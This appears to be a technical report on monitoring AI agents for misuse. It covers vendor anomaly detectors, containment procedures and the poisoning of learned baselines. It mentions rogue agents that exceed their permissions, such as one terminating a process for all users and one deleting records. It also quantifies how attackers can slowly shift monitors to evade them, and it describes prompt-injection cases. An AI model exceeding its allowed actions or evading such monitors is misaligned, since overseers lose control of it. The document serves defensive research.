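Google and Snowflake screen sessions in stages. A lightweight check covers every session, and a more capable model reads only the suspicious ones. This avoids most of the computation needed for a language model to reread each session after every tool call, as TrajAD's monitor can. For a company with 18,000 sessions a day and twelve calls in each, rereading after every call would mean 216,000 readings a day.

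Google presented Agent Anomaly Detection at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. By September it was in private preview, open only to customers who had requested access. Snowflake described its system, Dangerous Agent Activity Detection (DAAD), in October, after deploying it internally. Almost everything public about either system comes from the company that built it.

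### From an outlier to a verdict

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of detection. The first runs statistical tests and small machine-learning models over the logs to find unusual sessions. In the second, a language model reads each flagged session, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language. The third examines individual tool calls, including how their parameters changed during the session.

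Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* follows one case through the layers. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly with different offsets (starting positions in the list) until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The calls may cause no errors and break no explicit policy.

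The first layer flags the session because of the number of calls and their repetition. The second reads the whole exchange and identifies the large batches and jumping offsets as systematic scraping. The system then issues a finding in the category "resource exhaustion", with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends three actions:

- limiting the rate at which this user can call `list_inventory`, or blocking the tool for the user
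- restricting bulk access to the inventory through authorisation checks
- raising an alert when calls page through the list with large offsets

Like the departing analyst's fifty queries of 1,000 rows, these calls stand out only when counted over the whole session. The language model adds an interpretation, which depends partly on why the user wanted the catalogue, and the log may not contain that reason. An employee preparing for a stocktake could make the same calls.

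Google doesn't explain how it arrives at the 95% score, and has published no detection rate, false positive rate or test of how often findings with that score are correct. Two of the recommended actions are fixed limits that the company could have set before anyone used the agent, but the finding is still useful in those cases because it identifies a limit that the administrators forgot.

### What the first layer filters out

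The saving from screening can be large, and so can the reduction in false alarms. Let $t_1$ and $f_1$ be the shares of bad and harmless sessions that the first layer flags. Let $t_2$ and $f_2$ be the shares of those flagged sessions that the second layer confirms as bad. The whole system then has

$$TPR = t_1 t_2 \qquad FPR = f_1 f_2$$

In a hypothetical example, the first layer flags 80% of bad sessions and 2% of harmless ones. The second layer, a language model, reviews the flagged sessions and confirms 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 sessions are bad, the language model reviews 2,078 sessions and raises 172 alarms, of which 72 (about 42%) are real. This shows how two mediocre stages can produce a queue that people can work through.

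The system misses 28 bad sessions in this example, and 20 of them never reach the language model, so a better model wouldn't catch them. To catch them, the company would have to make the first layer more sensitive and pay for the model to read more harmless sessions.

This stage is most likely to miss attacks that add little activity. The planted instruction to email the customer contacts adds only two calls to the sales agent's session, so a test for volume and repetition would not flag it. Google lists indirect prompt injection among the threats its system covers, so the first layer may also use other signals, but the company hasn't said which.

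### Threat categories

Google takes four of its categories from the OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications and adds a fifth, resource exhaustion. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. The examples in the right-hand column apply the categories to data agents.

| Category | What Google Cloud includes | Example in a data agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse (ASI02) | Dangerous chains of tools, manipulated parameters, indirect prompt injection | A planted note makes the agent email customer contacts to an outsider |
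| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Forged personas, misplaced trust between agents, confused deputies (programs tricked into using their access for someone else) | A user reads a restricted table through the agent's shared account |
| Cascading failures (ASI08) | Endless loops, oscillating retries, faults that spread | The agent keeps rerunning SQL and Python that round numbers differently |
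| Rogue agents (ASI10) | Abandoning the assigned role, bypassing guardrails, departing from system instructions | The agent deletes duplicate orders although its instructions allow only reading |
| Resource exhaustion | Intentional or runaway use of computing power, tokens or bandwidth | One query combines every row of two enormous tables |

The four OWASP categories mostly describe agents that malfunction or have been misled. The inventory agent did what its user asked, which may be why a case of mass copying was classified as resource exhaustion. If a company routes findings by category, that label could send a possible data theft to the team that watches computing costs instead of the team that investigates theft.

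Some of these findings will also be ordinary failures, since an agent can loop without any attacker. Google has since released a separate tool for such problems. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes how the tool looks for recurring failures in production sessions and traces them to the agent's source code. In a replay of 32 sessions, developers reduced the number in which an agent bypassed seat selection from 15 to two by changing its prompt.

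Companies will also want their own categories. According to Help Net Security, Google is working on custom detectors that combine rules in ordinary language with deterministic ones, and it plans to let customers test them on past traffic. A sales department could write a rule against listing more than 500 customers in a session and check how many of last month's sessions it would have flagged. Such a test is good for estimating false alarms but much less useful for estimating missed attacks.

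Coverage is narrow for now. The agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime, use the Python version of Google's development kit and keep its logs in the United States. An administrator must also turn on the analysis for each agent. Agents that don't meet the requirements don't appear in the list of monitored agents, so an administrator can't use that list to find unmonitored ones. The logs must also contain the prompts and responses, which rules out companies that don't log this content for privacy reasons.

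### Snowflake adds roles and authorisation

DAAD has two stages. A light model screens each trace, which Snowflake calls a trajectory. A reasoning model then examines the flagged traces, using extra context such as the user's role in the organisation and the scope of their authorisation. Both stages return a decision, the supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score.

The context matters because a security tester who scans a company's network for weak machines leaves much the same trace as an intruder, and only the tester's authorisation distinguishes the two. Snowflake covers cyber threats, biological threats and breaches of company policy. Policy breaches concern data agents most directly. In one of Snowflake's examples, an agent resolving a support request retrieves restricted financial data and includes them in its reply to a user who has no right to see them.

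Authorisation is less helpful against the departing analyst, whose role includes access to the customer list. A model that treats the role as enough to explain the activity could dismiss the session that the first stage flagged. To prevent this, the context would have to include why the analyst needs the list, or at least how much of it the analyst normally reads.

Snowflake traces dangerous activity to two sources, agent overreach and user misuse. It has no separate category for an outsider's hidden instructions. DAAD might still flag the email with the customer contacts because it discloses data without authorisation, but a reviewer limited to these two sources would have to blame either the agent or the honest analyst.

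Snowflake removes access keys and user identities before the models read anything. *Beyond the Prompt*, Snowflake's second account of the detector, adds that aliases lasting one session replace these details, and that the detector evaluates findings per session. This protects employees' privacy, but presumably also prevents the models from recognising a person who spreads the copying over several weeks. Authorised reviewers can still see the identity, so a separate component could add up each user's totals.

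Snowflake's Data Exfiltration Detection, which is in private preview, seems closer to that purpose. Snowflake's *Defending Your Enterprise at the Speed of AI* describes it as looking for unusual data transfers, excessive downloads and sensitive data fetched through an agent. It would probably be more useful than DAAD to a company worried mainly about its customer list, though Snowflake gives no figures for it.

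### What Snowflake's trials measured

The first trial lasted three weeks and covered about 6,000 sessions by people whose job is to test the company's systems by attacking them. Snowflake reports that DAAD initially found potentially risky activity for every one of them, but raised no alerts after taking their authorised scope into account.

That is good evidence that context can suppress false alarms in a group that would otherwise produce a great many. The trial does not show that DAAD catches attacks, because it included no known unauthorised activity, and a second stage that dismissed everything would have had the same result. Snowflake could have tested whether DAAD catches attacks by having one tester go beyond the agreed scope.

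In the second trial, DAAD processed about 12,000 trajectories from a control group of engineering staff and flagged three people. In one case, further analysis confirmed that a rogue agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network enumeration, in which an intruder lists the machines and services on a network.

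Three people are too few to establish a rate, though one real case in three would be an excellent ratio for a security team. Snowflake also counts people rather than trajectories. It doesn't report how many engineers took part or how many of their trajectories DAAD flagged, so the trial gives no false positive rate to compare with those of TraceAegis or XGBoost.

Snowflake looked for missed cases by having three reasoning models independently review every trace, including those that DAAD had judged harmless. People then examined the traces on which the models disagreed. This is more than Google has described for its system. But Snowflake doesn't report how many missed cases the review found, and a dangerous session that all three models considered harmless would not have reached a person.

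DAAD processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. If each flag took ten minutes to review, a day's flags would take up to six hours. Because every false alarm is a flag, DAAD wrongly flags at most about 0.2% of trajectories, compared with 6% for TraceAegis in the procurement test. The two figures come from very different traffic, however, and the simulated purchases may have been harder to judge.

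The flag rate doesn't measure missed cases. If one trajectory in 1,000 were bad, 18 would be bad each day, and the 36 flags could include all of them or none. The rate can also fall because reviews are crashing, if the software treats a crashed review as a harmless result. According to *Beyond the Prompt*, Snowflake guards against this by keeping model errors, malformed answers and dropped inputs visible as failures, and by counting a run as finished only when no work remains unresolved.

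*Beyond the Prompt* also gives results for individual sessions. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from a fixed snapshot of internal data and reached these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

At most 8% of the flagged sessions were real problems, even counting every candidate and unresolved case. Much of the harmless work was security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. That finding is also a reason to be cautious about Google's 95% figure.

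The detector itself selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard, so Snowflake does not present these results as the detector's accuracy in production. It also doesn't explain how they relate to the trial that flagged three people. The 610 sessions may come from a version of the detector that used less context, since Snowflake writes that the results led it to put authorisation and requested scope ahead of escalation. *Beyond the Prompt* describes a detector that focuses on cyber misuse by users and isn't designed to find misaligned agents in general, while the October account includes agent overreach.

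In describing its plans, Snowflake cites 98.2% accuracy with fast models that decide in under a second. It doesn't describe the test data, and accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If one session in 1,000 were bad, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

### From a finding to a blocked call

Google's detection is asynchronous, so a finding can't stop the request that triggered it. To act on a finding, a developer adds a callback, which is code that runs at set points in the agent's work. According to Help Net Security, the application can fetch findings and use the callback to compare their severity and probability with thresholds the company chooses. If they exceed those thresholds, the callback can block further tool calls or halt a later turn of the conversation.

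How much data the callback protects depends on how soon the finding arrives. Suppose the catalogue has 5,000 items and the inventory agent retrieves 100 of them every two seconds, so the whole list takes 100 seconds. If the finding arrives after one minute, the user already has 3,000 items and the callback protects the other 2,000. If it arrives after two minutes, the user already has the whole list. The email with the customer contacts would be sent after only two calls. Google calls its analysis near real-time but gives no figure for the delay.

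Companies can also cut off the whole agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, starts with a separate baseline for each agent, because different agents have different normal patterns. For an agent that analyses data, it suggests tracking the number of queries and the joins across tables. When an anomaly exceeds a set severity, software carries out three steps in a fixed order:

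1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. It attaches a policy that denies everything to the role under which the agent uses AWS.
3. It notifies the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a safe alternative.

The snapshot comes first because isolating the agent could destroy evidence that investigators need. The second step matters because someone could restart a stopped agent with the same identity and permissions. But the policy applies only to actions the agent takes through its AWS role. If the agent also holds a password for a database elsewhere, the company must revoke that password separately.

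AWS aims to isolate an agent within minutes of detection, while a manual process can take hours. An agent can still finish two tool calls within those minutes, so this response is better suited to long incidents, such as an agent that keeps deleting records or a thief who copies customer data over an afternoon.

If thousands of employees share one data agent, isolating it by revoking its credentials over one suspicious session cuts off all of them. If Snowflake's detector had triggered this response automatically, the two engineers doing ordinary development could have brought an agent down for all its users. Blocking one tool for one user, as Google recommends in the inventory case, does much less damage when the finding is wrong.

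AWS therefore includes a manual override that lets staff isolate or restore an agent. Restoring one requires approval from more than one person, so that nobody reactivates a compromised agent too early. AWS also recommends testing the whole procedure every quarter. The guidance contains no measurements, so it is unknown how often its baselines would isolate a harmless agent.

Snowflake is more cautious about acting on a finding alone. It treats a finding as "an input to investigation", not as a conclusion about a person's intent or misconduct. Reviewers have to give a reason for every decision, and each decision stays on record even if someone later revises it. This caution seems justified, since 561 of 610 flagged sessions turned out to be authorised work.

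### Checks before the call and releases since October

Both companies also sell checks that run before a tool call. Snowflake's Cortex AI Gateway, through which agents reach models and tools, blocks unauthorised MCP calls and can stop an agent that reaches its spending limit. A spending limit wouldn't detect catalogue scraping, but it would end a runaway loop without needing a model to analyse the agent's behaviour. The gateway is in public preview, according to Snowflake's *Building the Modern AI Infrastructure Stack with Cortex AI Gateway*. Snowflake has promised to add DAAD to it soon.

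Google's counterpart checks the content of an agent's actions as well as its permissions. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for June 2026 introduce semantic governance policies, which compare a proposed tool call with the user's intent and the company's business rules while the agent runs. Such a policy could catch the planted email in time, but it would have more trouble with the catalogue scraping because the user asked for it.

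In November, Google Cloud added central management of these policies for agents in several projects. It also extended its agent gateway, in a limited preview, to agents that run in other companies' clouds. The release notes for 6 to 23 November list no change to Agent Anomaly Detection. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026), which covers Google security releases from early November, mentions none either. In those releases, agents analyse alerts and propose countermeasures, which a person approves.

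Staged screening can also run before an action. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a check on the commands and scripts that the Gemini assistant writes. Simple rules provide a fast path, and a language model vets commands before they run. The user has to wait for the slower model check, so it helps to settle as many cases as possible with rules.

Google acknowledges that no detector catches every injection, and it also uses fixed rules to limit which outside addresses Gemini can open or send information to. A similar rule for email recipients would keep the sales agent from sending the contact list to an unknown address, even if every detector had classified the session as normal.

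## How an attacker can shift a learned baseline

A learned baseline has to keep up with changes in normal work, so companies retrain detectors on recent activity, most of which nobody has checked. Anyone who can produce activity that the detector accepts can influence what it accepts after retraining.

The departing analyst copies 100 extra customers a day. Against a fixed baseline, the excess reaches three standard deviations after 36 days. If each day instead moves the baseline one sixtieth of the way towards that day's count, the baseline absorbs the copying while the evidence builds up. The accumulated excess then peaks at about 2.5 standard deviations after 75 days and declines, so the copying alone would never trigger an alarm set at three. This could happen even if the analyst did not know that the detector exists.

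### A detector built on a running mean

The simplest adaptive detector describes each session by a list of numbers, such as the queries run and the rows returned, and treats that list as a point in space. It keeps the mean $c$ of past points and accepts a new point $x$ if it lies within a fixed radius $r$:

$$\lVert x - c \rVert \le r$$

The detector updates its mean with each point it accepts, but if it rejects a point, it raises an alarm and leaves the mean unchanged. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) credit Nelson and Joseph's work of 2005 and 2006 with the first analysis of this design. Rejecting distant points limits how far an attacker can move the mean with one session, but not how many sessions the attacker can use to move it.

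To make the detector accept a session that is currently well outside the radius, an attacker has to move the mean towards that session. Each accepted point lies at most $r$ from the current mean, so it can move the mean by at most $r$ divided by the number of points in the average.

If the detector keeps all $n$ past points, the $k$-th attack point is one of $n + k$ and moves the mean by at most $r/(n+k)$. After $m$ attack points,

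$$\text{shift} \;\le\; r\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; r\ln\!\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

Each point counts for less than the one before. To shift the mean by $D$ radii, the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points, a bound given by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*

If the detector forgets old points so that $n$ stays fixed, every attack point can move the mean by $r/n$, and the steps add up:

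$$\text{shift} = \frac{r\,m}{n}$$

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived this second result and called the detector insecure if an attacker controls all of its new data. With $n$ = 1,000, the two formulas give these minimum numbers of attack points:

| Shift of the mean | Keeps all points | Forgets old points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 $r$ | About 200 | 180 |
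| 1 $r$ | About 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 $r$ | About 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 $r$ | About 147,000 | 5,000 |

The number of sessions an attacker needs scales with $n$, the number of past sessions in memory, so a newly deployed agent's baseline is the easiest to poison. When $n$ is 50, 150 accepted sessions can move a forgetting detector by three radii.

Both formulas assume that the attacker knows the method and the current mean, and supplies all the new points. They also assume, in the defender's favor, that the first $n$ points are clean and that the radius never changes. Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed partly because learning it would give attackers something else to poison. Many practical baselines do learn their tolerance. For example, a detector that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean accepts larger deviations when past values are more spread out.

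### Fast adaptation and cheap manipulation

Forgetting is useful because it lets the detector follow legitimate changes in people's work. Suppose the sales team's average session moves to a new point, close enough that the detector still accepts the team's sessions. With $n$ = 1,000, a detector that forgets covers 90% of the distance after about 2,300 sessions. One that keeps every session needs 9,000, and it adapts more slowly as it accumulates sessions. Once it holds 100,000, the same adjustment takes 900,000 more.

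A company can make a forgetting detector harder to manipulate by choosing a larger $n$, but the detector then adapts more slowly in the same proportion. With $n$ = 10,000, an attacker needs 30,000 points to shift the baseline by three radii, and the detector needs about 23,000 sessions to follow the sales team. No value of $n$ lets the detector adapt quickly to honest changes while slowing an attacker, because the update rule does not distinguish between them.

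If the company switches to a new model and all its sessions fall outside the radius, the detector rejects every one and does not learn from them, so someone has to reset the baseline by hand. An attacker's gradual changes can therefore shift the baseline more easily than a sudden legitimate change can.

Keeping all past data isn't safe either. Old mistakes stay in the average, although newer data dilutes them, whereas in TraceAegis a single bad trace can permanently loosen the order check.

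Kloft and Laskov also examined one rule that replaces the stored point closest to the new one, which should keep the memory varied, making it harder to fill with similar attack points. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still advanced at a steady rate. It advanced faster as the number of features grew, and with many features this rule was even easier to defeat than replacing an average point. That is discouraging for query profiles, which can have a separate feature for every database column.

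A baseline can also shift without an attacker. Suppose an agent starts adding customers' phone numbers to a few answers that don't need them, and does so a little more often each month. If the sessions stay within the radius, the detector gradually learns to treat this overreach as normal. An attacker can also hide malicious changes among legitimate ones. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes this risk in greenhouses, where a detector retrains on recent sensor readings to keep up with plant growth and the seasons. An attacker could add small deviations to these gradual changes until the detector accepts clearly abnormal conditions. The paper is a threat analysis, and greenhouse sensors are much more predictable than people asking a data agent questions.

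### The distance to a real attack

The exponential bound is reassuring only if the attacker's target lies far from normal. Keeping all the data raises the number of points an attacker needs for a shift of 0.18 radii from 180 to only about 200.

Kloft and Laskov found real attacks at such distances. They recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and compared them with 20 known exploits, describing each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary of normal traffic.

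In a test with 250 stored requests, an attacker who controlled all new traffic could get the exploits accepted by replacing about 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the number stored. The mean moved at roughly half the theoretical speed because each point had to correspond to a valid web request.

Those distances don't carry over to a data agent because they depend on the features. A payroll query from a sales account may lie far outside the sales profile. The departing analyst's export of 1,000 customers may lie just outside it, or already inside, in which case the analyst doesn't need to shift the baseline.

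### Limiting the attacker's share

In practice, an attacker rarely supplies all the new data. Suppose a share $\nu$ of sessions comes from the attacker and the rest still average at the original mean. Once the mean has moved by $D$ radii, the attacker's sessions push it forward by $\nu r/n$ per session on average, while the honest ones pull it back by $(1-\nu)Dr/n$. The two forces balance at

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

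An attacker with 5% of the traffic therefore can't push the expected shift beyond 0.053 radii, however long the attack continues. A shift of three radii would require 75% of the traffic. This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, and it holds even though the detector phases out old data.

For the 20 exploits, the required share of traffic ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov simulated the exploit that required the largest share. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, close to the predicted 15.2%. The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest traffic, however far the mean has moved.

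In a sales department of 50 people who use the agent equally, one analyst supplies 2% of the sessions and can shift the shared baseline by about 0.02 radii. An analyst who runs far more sessions than anyone else could shift it further, so the company would have to cap each user's share of the sessions in the baseline.

Separate baselines per user limit the damage, since an analyst who poisons their own baseline doesn't loosen payroll's baseline. But the analyst supplies all the data in their own baseline, so $\nu$ is 1 and the cap no longer applies. One compromise is to require each session to fit both the user's own history and the department's. The analyst could then shift the personal baseline freely, but would still have to stay within a baseline shared with 49 colleagues. Barreno and colleagues discuss a similar tradeoff between training on one user's data and on many users' data, and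 conclude that its effect on security is not well understood.

### Checking an update before it takes effect

As the mean moves towards the attacker's target, some honest sessions on the other side fall outside the radius. These sessions cause false alarms, which defenders can measure. They also no longer pull the mean back, so the attacker can move it further more easily.

Kloft and Laskov propose a ceiling $\alpha$ on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds it, the system stops learning or returns to a safe earlier version. With the ceiling in place, the expected shift cannot exceed

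$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

radii. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a ceiling of 0.5%, the limit is 0.058 radii, barely above the 0.053 from the simpler formula. A ceiling of 0.5% suited the web traffic without disrupting normal operation.

It would probably not suit a data agent. TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 6% of normal purchases without any poisoning, so a 0.5% ceiling would keep such a detector from learning. Raising the ceiling to 6% doubles the possible shift to 0.12 radii. The company would also need people to check which alarms are false, and a legitimate change in work could push the false alarm rate over the ceiling and undo useful learning.

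Delaying updates makes this check more practical. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for instance for 24 hours, to collect enough to estimate the false positive rate before updating the detector. A company with few sessions would have to wait longer. The delay also gives investigators time to remove a suspect's sessions before they enter the baseline, but it causes more false alarms whenever legitimate work changes quickly.

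A series of small updates can each look harmless, so the company also needs a fixed reference, such as a reviewed baseline. It could refuse any update that moves the mean more than a chosen distance from that baseline. The total shift then can't exceed that distance, no matter how many sessions the attacker runs. Compared with the fixed baseline, the analyst's copying would again stand out after 36 days. Larger legitimate changes would need a person's approval, and an overworked reviewer might approve a malicious change along with them.

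Barreno and colleagues propose testing a retrained detector on known intrusions, variants of them and random points that resemble them. If the detector misses unusually many, someone may have poisoned it. For the sales agent, the test set could include a session that emails customer contacts to an outsider. Barreno and colleagues described their defences as speculative in 2006, and this test can reveal a shift only towards attacks that someone has thought to include.

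Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) use a reference in a similar way in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. They look for poisoning by comparing a network intrusion detector's behaviour with that of a distilled model, which is trained to imitate another model. They also planted backdoors, which make a model misclassify inputs containing a particular trigger but work almost normally on others. Poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data was enough. The 5% to 15% that an attacker needed against the running mean therefore can't be used to judge how safe a neural network is.

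Some systems add a drift detector, which warns that the data have changed since training. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the classifiers' drift detectors. A company would have to test both the classifier and the drift detector, preferably together.

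### ANTIDOTE and robust statistics

Another defence is to replace the mean with a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median. If an analyst's last five daily counts are 280, 290, 300, 310 and 320, both the mean and the median are 300. Changing the last count to 900 raises the mean to 416 and leaves the median at 300.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applied this idea to a detector for Abilene, a research backbone network. The original detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic across all the links varies most. Four directions described most of Abilene's traffic. The detector raised an alarm when too much of a new measurement lay outside them, and it retrained every week.

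The attacker in the study wanted to flood a victim with traffic without the flood being noticed as it crossed the network. By adding traffic along the same route during the training week, the attacker could make large variations there look normal. This poisoning increases the learned variance rather than shifting the mean, so it exploits the kind of tolerance that Kloft and Laskov's fixed radius rules out.

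In their main tests, Rubinstein and colleagues trained a PCA detector on one week of real traffic and inserted artificial floods into the next week's, on each of 144 routes at each of 2,016 five-minute intervals. Without poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of the floods. When an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, increased the average load by 10%, the miss rate rose to 38%. With 30% more traffic, it exceeded 90%. They consider such complete knowledge unrealistic and expect that much extra traffic to attract attention. An attacker who knew only the current traffic on one link was less effective, but the researchers still judged the attack a success.

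They also tested a version in which the extra traffic grew gradually over several weeks. Each week, before retraining, the detector removed the anomalies it had found, much as the running mean rejects distant points. The traffic it had accepted stayed in the training data and caused the detector to flag less the following week. This version raised the share of missed attacks as high as the faster methods did, with far less extra traffic.

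The robust detector, ANTIDOTE, looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation, the measure of spread in Kamra's outlier test, rather than the largest variance, as PCA does. It also centres the data on a form of median and sets the alarm threshold with robust statistics. Under heavy poisoning, its main direction moved noticeably less than PCA's. Rubinstein and colleagues report that it balanced missed attacks and false alarms much better than PCA on poisoned data and performed about as well as PCA on clean data.

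Rubinstein and colleagues tested the gradual attack on simulated traffic that was stable from week to week, because Abilene's real traffic changed too much for PCA to work consistently. They explain that a detector has difficulty telling harmless drift from poisoning in changing data. A data agent's work probably changes at least as much as Abilene's traffic, so ANTIDOTE is encouraging evidence for robust statistics but doesn't show how well they would work for a data agent.

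Robust statistics also wouldn't catch the analyst who copies 100 extra customer records a day. The extra copying turns few days into outliers, and it raises the median along with the mean. The problem is worse with a personal baseline, because a median is robust only while most of the data come from honest work. Like TraceAegis's removal of outliers, robust methods can cause false alarms about rare but legitimate work.

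### Evidence on AI agents

A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that poisoned the learned baseline of an AI agent's behaviour. The formulas apply to any detector that follows the running-mean rule, but nobody appears to have measured how far an agent's harmful sessions lie from its normal ones, or what share of the data an attacker would need. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned points needed to attack several other detectors and checks the estimates on standard datasets. A company could adapt that method to its own traces.

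Even in industrial control, a field with a longer history, researchers have studied corrupted training data much less than attempts to evade a finished detector, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). The paper also distinguishes poisoning through later updates from contamination of the initial training data, and Kloft and Laskov's limits cover only the updates. If the analyst was already copying customer data when the company built the baseline, a fixed reference would keep treating the copying as normal.

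The closest work on agents is about attacks on their memory rather than on monitors. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack in which a user supplies documents that present unsafe procedures, such as skipping validation, as proven good practice. The agent stores them as past successes and imitates them in later tasks, including other users' tasks. A monitor retrained on those sessions could learn to treat the unsafe procedure as normal. The sessions would come from many honest accounts, so a cap on each user's share of the baseline wouldn't keep them out.

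## AutoSpec and VEPA: rules revised from feedback

A learned baseline can shift as it follows traffic that nobody has checked, whereas a guardrail made of explicit rules can stay the same until someone reports a mistake and the rule responsible is changed. Two systems work this way. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repairs rules that an expert wrote, while *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with no rules and adds them as feedback arrives. In both, ordinary software applies the finished rules, so variation in a language model's output can't change the decision.

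### How AutoSpec repairs a rule

AutoSpec builds its rules from predicates, which are small programs that answer yes or no about one event, such as whether a command deletes files. A rule fires when all its conditions hold for the same event, and a session counts as unsafe if any rule fires at any point. People label whole sessions as safe or unsafe, so a reviewer doesn't have to find the exact step that went wrong. Each repair then takes four steps:

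1. Run the current rules on all the labelled sessions and collect the mistakes, which are false alarms and missed unsafe sessions.
2. Find the predicates that distinguish the missed sessions from the false alarms.
3. Use those predicates to generate edited versions of the rules.
4. Test each version on all the labelled sessions and keep the best one if it improves the score.

The second step uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit labelled examples. The solver receives background facts $B$, which record the predicates that hold for each event. It looks for a hypothesis $H$ that, together with those facts, implies every positive example $e^+$ and no negative example $e^-$:

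$$B \cup H \models e^+ \qquad\qquad B \cup H \not\models e^-$$

Here the missed unsafe sessions are the positive examples and the false alarms are the negative. The solver prefers the hypothesis with the fewest predicates, which keeps the result readable and reduces the risk of overfitting to a few odd cases.

AutoSpec can edit a rule in four ways. Adding a condition or an exception narrows the rule and removes false alarms. Dropping a condition widens it, and adding a separate branch covers a new kind of unsafe session. AutoSpec compares versions by F1 score and breaks ties in favor of higher precision.

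### Repairing a rule about phone numbers

Ma and colleagues did not test the method on database agents, but it only needs predicates that describe tool calls. Suppose a company's first rule flags any query that reads customers' phone numbers, and reviewers have labelled 10 sessions as unsafe and 40 as safe.

The rule catches 8 unsafe sessions and raises 12 false alarms. In 11 of the false alarms, the agent only counted how many customers had a phone number on file. AutoSpec therefore adds an exception for queries that return only aggregates, such as counts. One false alarm remains, in which the agent looked up a single phone number so that a salesperson could return a call.

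In the two missed sessions, the agent exported every customer's name and email address. A branch that flags queries that read email addresses without any filter would catch both. Flagging every query that reads email addresses would be simpler and would also separate these sessions from the remaining false alarm, but it would flag six safe sessions that looked up a single address. That would lower the score, so AutoSpec would reject the simpler branch.

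| Version of the rule | Unsafe sessions caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 40) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads phone numbers | 8 | 12 | 0.53 |
| With the exception for aggregates | 8 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Also flags any query that reads email addresses | 10 | 7 | 0.74 |
| Also flags only unfiltered queries that read email addresses | 10 | 1 | 0.95 |

The final rule flags a query if

$$(\text{phone} \wedge \neg\,\text{aggregate}) \vee (\text{email} \wedge \text{unfiltered})$$

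With a target score of 0.95, the process stops here and leaves one false alarm.

A revised rule can misjudge sessions that the original judged correctly, even though every version is tested on all the labelled sessions. If the exception had removed the same 11 false alarms but let through one unsafe session that the original rule caught, F1 would still have risen from 0.53 to 0.78. AutoSpec would have accepted the edit, because F1 gives a missed attack and a false alarm equal weight.

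### AutoSpec's results on code and household robots

Ma and colleagues used 191 sessions of agents running Python code and 100 sessions of simulated household robots. They compared AutoSpec with the expert's original rules, with a language model given ten labelled examples, and with a version of AutoSpec that chose predicates using simple statistics.

| Method | Code: F1 | Code: false alarms / missed | Robots: F1 | Robots: false alarms / missed |
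|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| Language model | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

The expert's rules were much too strict for code and much too lenient for robots, and AutoSpec corrected both problems. Assuming the code test included the same share of the safe sessions as of the unsafe ones, or about 42 safe sessions, its false positive rate fell from roughly 74% to 5%. For robots, the rate rose from zero to about 8%, but the revised rules caught 32 more unsafe sessions.

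The paper presents these as results on sessions that AutoSpec hadn't learned from, but that is doubtful. The robot test contains all 52 unsafe sessions in the dataset, and both of AutoSpec's F1 scores are identical to its scores on the training data.

In a more convincing test, AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the tasks and applied them to the other 30%. On code tasks, it caught 91.7% of the unsafe sessions with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.957. On robot tasks, its F1 was 0.842, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.889. If the robot test had 30 sessions, these figures best fit four false alarms among 12 safe sessions, a false positive rate of one third. The rules therefore probably work well on new code tasks, but the evidence for robot tasks is weak.

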